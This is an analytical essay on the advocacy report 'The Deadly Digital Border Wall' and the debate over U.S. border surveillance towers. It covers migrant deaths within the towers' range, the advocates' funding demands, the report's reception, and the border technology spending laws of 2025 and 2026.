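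The work took fifteen months. Texas has no public statewide database of migrant deaths, so the reporters requested records from sheriffs in 17 counties and received usable ones from 14. They combined these with data from humanitarian groups and EFF's map of the towers. They looked for each tower in dated satellite images to avoid counting deaths that happened before a nearby tower existed, and worked with the chief medical examiner in Tucson to develop a way to estimate when each person had died. They also checked whether hills would have blocked the towers' view, and concluded that most of the deaths were not in blind spots.

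MIT Technology Review describes its total as an undercount, mainly because about 200 of the roughly 800 towers were missing from the map. But 1,050 may also overstate how many people a working camera could have seen. Advertised range is what a manufacturer promises in good conditions. Some towers were also out of order. According to an internal Border Patrol memo from 2024, obtained by NBC News, 30% of the cameras in the older remote video system were broken. And the place where someone died does not show how long they were in range.

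José Morales Bernal's case is harder to explain away. He was 31 when he crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Landfill employees, not the Border Patrol, first spotted him. His body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy found that he died of environmental exposure.

Current and former agents and officials told the reporters that such failures occurred partly because software sometimes classified groups of people as cattle and some towers failed to record crossings at all. Agents also said there were too few of them to answer every alert, as the inspector general had found in Texas years earlier.

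Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. The second point is logically correct, since a tower may have sent an alert that no agent acted on. But only CBP's records could show whether this happened in a given case, and the agency does not disclose which alerts it received around the time of a death. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said that the towers detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and alert agents. Beckham added that the agency judges the technology by detection, response coordination, agents' safety and "mission outcomes". Neither reply explains the deaths, and MIT Technology Review says that neither CBP nor Anduril addressed its detailed questions in substance.

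### Two different ways to fail

"The Deadly Digital Border Wall" argues that surveillance towers push people onto routes where no one can see them, which would lead to deaths outside the towers' view. The investigation concerns deaths within that view, caused by failures to detect people or to respond, so it does not prove the report's claim.

A tower that misses an exhausted walker leaves that person no worse off than if there were no tower, unless CBP has moved patrols elsewhere because it relies on the tower. Such failures are strong grounds for saying that the towers do not do what the government pays for, but they do not show that the towers cause deaths. If towers push large numbers of migrants onto more dangerous routes, however, even a working tower can cause deaths.

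The two can occur together. *She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes the death of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed near Otay Mountain in California in September 2025. In her last voice message, she told her family that she could not go on. She died a mile from a General Dynamics tower and 1.4 miles from an Anduril tower, though the Anduril tower was on the far side of a hill. The Times of San Diego analysis, which focused on the mountain, counted at least 138 cases in four years in which remains lay within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places. Some of the people who died in the other places may have chosen their route because a ridge hid it, which would be displacement within a tower's nominal range.

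The overall figures don't show how much each mechanism contributes. About 1,050 of the 4,000 death sites, or 26%, were within range of a mapped tower. A critic might say that this share is shockingly high for ground under constant watch. CBP could answer that most deaths happened where it had no towers, and ask for more towers.

Both readings leave out how many people walked within range of the towers and how many walked elsewhere. If migrants spent half their walking time within range, the death rate there would be about a third of the rate elsewhere, and the towers would look protective. If they spent only a tenth of their time within range, the death rate there would be about three times the rate elsewhere. No one knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

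Even with those numbers, the comparison could mislead. CBP puts towers on busy routes, some of which were dangerous before the towers were there. Towers could also cause deaths while the death rate near them stayed low, if people went around them and died elsewhere. The figure for Anduril could mislead too, because its towers account for about a tenth of the deaths in range but have been in place for a much shorter time than most of the others.

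### The claim that towers save lives

Phippen noted in 2021 that defence companies, Democrats and President Biden presented the smart wall as a humane alternative to a physical one. Part of their case is that a camera can find someone in trouble. Petra Molnar of York University's Refugee Law Lab told The American Prospect (2025) that people would take more roundabout routes to avoid surveillance and die in greater numbers. A CBP spokesperson denied this and said that preventing loss of life was "core to our mission" and that agents try to rescue people in distress. CBP has run a Missing Migrant Program since 2017 and has installed beacons in the desert that people can use to call for help.

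Any fair account of the Border Patrol's effect on deaths has to include the migrants it rescues. CBP says that the Border Patrol rescued about 5,000 migrants on the southwest border between October 2019 and September 2020, or roughly twenty for each body in the count that the three groups cite. But the figure does not show how many of those rescues began because a surveillance tower spotted someone. A beacon, a phone call or a patrol could have led agents to the same people, and none of these pushes anyone onto a harder route.

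Detection also helps a dying person only if someone comes quickly. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* describes agents who turned a camera towards a group on a mountain ridge after the group tripped a motion sensor. The people were about eight miles away and slightly blurred on the screen. The agents knew the likely path and planned to intercept the group when it came down the mountain. Waiting is a sensible way to make arrests, since agents reckon they have about three days to catch someone who has reached a town, but it could be fatal for a walker with heatstroke.

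Volunteers who search for the missing doubt that CBP gives much weight to rescue when it uses the towers. Bryce Peterson of No More Deaths told the reporters in San Diego that people in need of rescue "are not a priority". Rafael Hernández Larraenza, of the search group Desert Angels, thought some towers were "just adornment". Both men see the cases in which help did not come, so their experience is not representative. CBP could answer them with data if it recorded which rescues a tower made possible.

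CBP could also study the failures, as MIT Technology Review urged, by checking every migrant death against its internal list of towers and finding out why no one reached the person sooner. It has no process for this, and the reporters' sources said it had never done a general audit of deaths near the towers. It would have to act quickly in each case, because it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Searchers collected Gómez Hernández's remains about two weeks after she died, but other bodies near the towers lay unnoticed for months.

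## What the report demanded and how it was received

Mijente, Just Futures Law and the No Border Wall Coalition put nearly all their demands on one page, at the end of the executive summary. They ask for six things:

- Lawmakers should stop funding the digital border wall.
- The government should immediately cease deploying "physical systems like surveillance towers and drones".
- It should repair the areas that construction of the physical wall destroyed or harmed.
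- It should invest in border communities, which have some of the highest poverty rates in the country.
- It should create a humanitarian system for welcoming migrants, without automatic surveillance and incarceration.
- The public should "expose, protest, and boycott" the companies that profit.

The groups do not specify a sum, a bill or a timetable beyond "immediately", or say what border enforcement, if any, would remain. Ceasing to deploy towers could mean building no more of them or taking down the existing ones. The call for an immediate halt covers only physical equipment, while for fingerprints, DNA and phone searches the groups ask only for an end to funding.

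The report's demands were too vague for a sympathetic member of Congress to know what to vote for, though a short report for organisers doesn't need to contain a draft bill. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future was more specific in its petition *Defund the Digital Border Wall*, which apparently dates from early 2022. The petition asked Biden to request no money for the digital wall in his 2023 budget and Congress to reject any such funding. It also asked for money already earmarked for surveillance to go to education, housing and healthcare in migrant and border communities.

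### From "curtail" to "stop"

Most of the demands come from the open letter of 25 February 2021, which the three groups signed as part of a coalition of about 40 organisations. *Privacy, Immigrant Rights Groups Slam Biden's Smart Wall* (Mills Rodrigo, 2021), a story for The Hill, quotes the letter's central passage. The signatories wanted the government to stop asking how to deter migrants more efficiently and instead invest in border communities, restore land harmed by the wall, welcome people seeking safety and "curtail funding for invasive surveillance technologies".

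The October report repeats much of this wording but makes a stronger demand about funding. In between, Just Futures Law and Mijente had written a factsheet on the 2022 budget, *The Dangers of a Tech Wall*, which the immigrant-rights network NNIRR also posted. It asked Congress to cut the department's surveillance and technology budget by at least half and to require at least 60 days of public comment before any new deployment. The October report calls for ending the funding altogether and drops the request for a comment period. The groups may have changed their audience more than their beliefs, since a request to an appropriations committee has to be something the committee could grant.

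In the letter, the signatories also explained why they distrusted the oversight proposed in Biden's immigration bill, which would have required the department's inspector general to check that border systems were effective, cost-effective and the least intrusive means available. They objected that the inspector general lacked authority and would measure how well the systems deterred migrants, which they considered the wrong goal.

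Opposing the bill also risked losing the path to citizenship it offered 11 million people. EPIC (2021), a privacy organisation in the coalition, described the letter as a call to abandon the bill. According to Mills Rodrigo, the signatories held that immigrants should not have to accept more surveillance in exchange for protection from deportation.

### End the technology or regulate it?

The three groups want people to oppose the digital wall "at all costs", as they would oppose more deportations or more detention centres, and never suggest that safeguards would make it acceptable. They argue that anyone a tower detects enters the same system of detention and deportation as other undocumented migrants, so a better tower would only put people into that system more efficiently. An essay in Inquest, a magazine that campaigns against mass incarceration, similarly argues that correcting bias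 in software helps the state do more effectively what it should not be doing at all.

That argument is consistent, but it assumes that the enforcement system is unjust. Someone who thinks a government may sometimes turn people back has little reason to accept the argument. It also fits poorly with some of the groups' own evidence. They cite false facial-recognition matches that led police to arrest innocent Black men. Better software could reduce that harm, and so could a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone.

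Other critics have asked for less than the report did. In 2019, when House Democrats offered border technology in place of Trump's wall, Evan Greer of Fight for the Future told Common Dreams that Congress should be "reviewing and limiting" existing programmes. EFF uses lawsuits, public records requests and research trips to find out what equipment the government has installed. Josh Sewell of the watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense wants "robust evaluation" of the technology, to avoid another failure like SBInet. He also accuses the Trump administration of overseeing the spending poorly, which CBP denies. The reporters who mapped deaths near the towers wanted CBP to audit each one.

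The best argument for this approach is that people who disagree about immigration can support it. It also produces evidence that abolitionists need. Without EFF's map, the reporters would have had much less to compare with the places where migrants died. The approach could also help residents soon. Ricky Garza of the Southern Border Communities Coalition told Santana that people have found ground sensors on their property that they never agreed to. A rule requiring consent would deal with that complaint whatever Congress decided about the rest of the system.

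Abolitionists reply that oversight can leave the system intact or even enlarge it. According to the factsheet, the inspector general had found since at least 2017 that CBP did not assess whether its technology worked, yet still described the agency's technology funding as too constrained. In January 2026, Fight for the Future organised a letter to Congress, which it announced in *40 tech justice orgs call to defund ice* (2026). A statement in the announcement dismissed body cameras and better training as far short of what was needed. In June, Congress gave ICE another $31 billion for immigration enforcement and listed body cameras among the permitted uses. That the same law funded both a safeguard and a large expansion fits the abolitionists' argument, though it doesn't show that the cameras are useless.

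Many Democrats presented border technology as the decent alternative to a wall. The Transnational Institute recounts that in July 2020 Nita Lowey, then chair of the House Appropriations Committee, praised a budget with "strong investments in modern, effective technologies" and no money for Trump's wall. The most persuasive case for the technology combines two arguments, that it saves lives and that a steel barrier is expensive and people can climb it with a ladder. Phippen describes this as the vision Biden was counting on.

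Some opponents of the wall already doubted that surveillance technology was an acceptable alternative. Defenders of Wildlife's letter to Congress, *Please Oppose Border Wall and Remediate Harms in FY22 Appropriations* (2021), asked for money to repair the damage from wall construction and warned that a "virtual" wall was not a humane or benign substitute.

CBP defends the technology as efficient. At a time of record arrivals and staff shortages, the agency told Axios for *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023) that the autonomous towers were better at detecting abnormal activity. The efficiency argument doesn't depend on technology replacing a wall, and it has outlasted the humanitarian argument. CBP now calls the technology "complementary" to the barrier.

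### A small reception

The report seems to have received little press coverage beyond LaSusa's story in Law360 on the day of release and a paragraph in a newsletter by Documented, a New York newsroom that covers immigration. Garcia (2021), in *Report Details ‘Digital’ Border Wall Protections*, lists the towers, biometrics and phone searches but leaves out the deaths, the contractors' profits and the demands. The word "protections" in the headline nearly reverses the groups' meaning.

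Neither CBP nor Anduril appears to have answered the report publicly. The Migration Technology Monitor, a project that documents border technology, lists the report among its resources. Mijente promoted it again in May 2025 in *5 Important Reports That Meet This Moment* (Batista, 2025), which omits "Border" from the title and calls it "The Deadly Digital Wall".

The February letter attracted more attention, perhaps because it had about 40 signatories and opposed a bill. The Hill obtained it in advance, and the trade publication Biometric Update covered it in *Rights activists aren’t taking President Biden’s word on ‘humane’ border biometrics*. In June 2021, almost five months before the report came out, Representatives Raúl Grijalva and Rashida Tlaib voiced concern about border surveillance at an online forum that Just Futures Law and Mijente hosted. According to Guerrero, they had not formally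 condemned Biden's plan.

Coverage of *Smart Borders or a Humane World?*, a companion report that the Immigrant Defense Project and the Transnational Institute published earlier the same month, is easily mistaken for coverage of *The Deadly Digital Border Wall*. The two reports make similar arguments, and Mijente, Just Futures Law and the No Border Wall Coalition all endorsed the earlier one. Latino Rebels' *‘Smart Borders’ Reinforce Inhumane Immigration Policies* (2021) covers only the companion report. The figure it repeats, $55.1 billion in CBP and ICE contracts between 2008 and 2020, also comes from that report alone.

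### Funding under Biden

Congress kept funding the digital wall, as Julie Mao of Just Futures Law had predicted in 2021. She told Guerrero that legislators sometimes give CBP more for surveillance than it requests. Fight for the Future said in its petition that Democrats had just approved $415.4 million for towers, drones and ankle monitors.

That total is nearly half below the $780 million that the three groups give for the department's technology and surveillance in 2021, a difference close to the cut the factsheet had requested. But the two totals cover different things, so comparing them cannot show whether spending fell. Ankle monitors, for example, track people whom ICE has released inside the country. CBP also went on adding towers. The ACLU's *Defund Hate FY23 NGO Letter*, a coalition letter on the following year's budget, complained that the government was still building physical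 barriers as well as carrying out mass surveillance of the region.

### The 2025 law and its successor

The large increase came under Trump, who signed a spending law on 4 July 2025 that gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology and screening, available until September 2029. That is about eight times the $743 million that the three groups say CBP received for technology and surveillance from 2017 to 2020. But the new sum covers much more than surveillance. Under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004*, CBP may also spend it on drug-scanning equipment, aircraft and boats, the screening of unaccompanied children, and events "commemorating" border security.

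The section also lets CBP spend the money on towers on the southwest or northern border only if it has tested them and accepted them as autonomous. This rule briefly left Anduril as the only approved tower supplier. To qualify, a system must rely on software, such as artificial intelligence, to accurately detect, identify and track things of interest, and it must be able to adjust its own operation without continuous human control. The rule applies only to money from this section, so it is not a general ban on other towers.

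Like the rules that advocates of regulation want, this one requires equipment to pass a test before the government buys it, but it does little for them. The government runs the test itself, and the law sets no error rate, doesn't require evidence that towers lead to arrests or rescues, and doesn't address privacy or deaths.

In June 2026 Congress added $3.45 billion for border technology, with the same restriction, in the *Secure America Act* (2026). Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion* notes that the law sets no separate amounts for facial recognition, fingerprints or any named system, so CBP will decide how to divide the money.

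These laws also make the demand to defund harder to carry out. In 2021 the groups were lobbying over annual budgets, so they had a new chance each year to seek cuts. Federal Budget IQ's *Reconciliation 2.0 Crosses the Finish Line* explains that the 2026 law replaces some of that ordinary funding as well as adding to it. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, calculates that ICE and CBP had $118 billion unspent in April 2026 and $183 billion available after the new law. The agencies could keep buying for years even if Congress refused every future request, unless it also took back money it had already granted.

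### A wall with sensors

The 2025 law set aside a much larger sum for the wall itself. The Senate Budget Committee's *Title IX—Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* puts it at $46.55 billion for barriers, access roads and equipment such as cameras, lights and sensors. The administration calls the result a "smart wall". The text does not divide the money between steel and electronics, so the full amount cannot be counted as surveillance spending.

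According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump is building a ‘smart wall’ on border. Here’s what that means*, the finished system would have more than 1,400 miles of barrier. Another 535 miles would have detection technology but no wall, and CBP is adding technology to 550 miles of barrier that lacked it. Santana reports that the equipment includes buried fibre-optic cables that sense movement and software that analyses the signals. CBP had built 74 miles of new wall between Trump's return and mid-June 2026, and its commissioner said it was building six miles a week.

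The programme undermines the Democrats' old argument, because most of the border is getting both a barrier and sensors. It doesn't prove that buying technology under Biden led to the wall. A different president and Congress chose to build it, and might have done so without the earlier purchases.

Technology did replace the wall in one area, Big Bend in Texas, which includes a national park. Plans for a barrier there met strong opposition from both parties, and CBP now says that in the most sensitive parts it will use detection technology, patrol roads and some vehicle barriers instead of the 30-foot wall. That is a gain for people who wanted to protect the landscape. But Clara Benson, a founder of the No Big Bend Wall coalition, told Santana that residents still fear the plan will be "quite damaging", and bright lights could spoil some of the country's best night skies.

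The groups' other demands of government have fared no better. They called for repairing the damage done by the old wall, but new construction has since gone ahead. They also called for investment in border communities, but named no sum or projects against which to judge progress. Detention policy has moved in the opposite direction from what they wanted. The *Secure America Act* reserves at least $350 million for arresting and transferring certain migrants in places that don't cooperate with ICE. ICE can't use that money to release them or place them on alternatives to detention, except where existing law requires it. These migrants include adults charged only with crossing the border illegally.

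### The boycott, and the groups' later work

Contract records show no sign that a boycott has hurt the tower companies. CBP chose Elbit and General Dynamics again in 2023 and placed its largest known order with Anduril in 2025. Some investors, including Norway's state pension fund and the bank HSBC, had already dropped Elbit before the report came out. The Norwegian fund did so in 2009 over Israel's barrier in the West Bank.

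Consumer pressure was likely to be weak against companies that sell mainly to governments. It is more likely to work on a supplier such as Amazon, whose cloud division the groups name as the host of the planned HART database, but border work is a tiny part of Amazon's business. No Tech for ICE offered readers toolkits for starting local campaigns against such companies, but the report sets no target for any of them.

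Mijente and Just Futures Law have since paid more attention to enforcement inside the country. *Sabotaging Sanctuary* (2022), which they published with Colorado groups, describes how data brokers help ICE get around local limits on cooperation. Their *Automating Deportation* (2024) examines the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI to decide applications for immigration benefits, label people "public safety threats" and locate them for deportation. These systems affect people who may never have passed a border tower, and critics can argue against the systems without proving that surveillance causes deaths in the desert.
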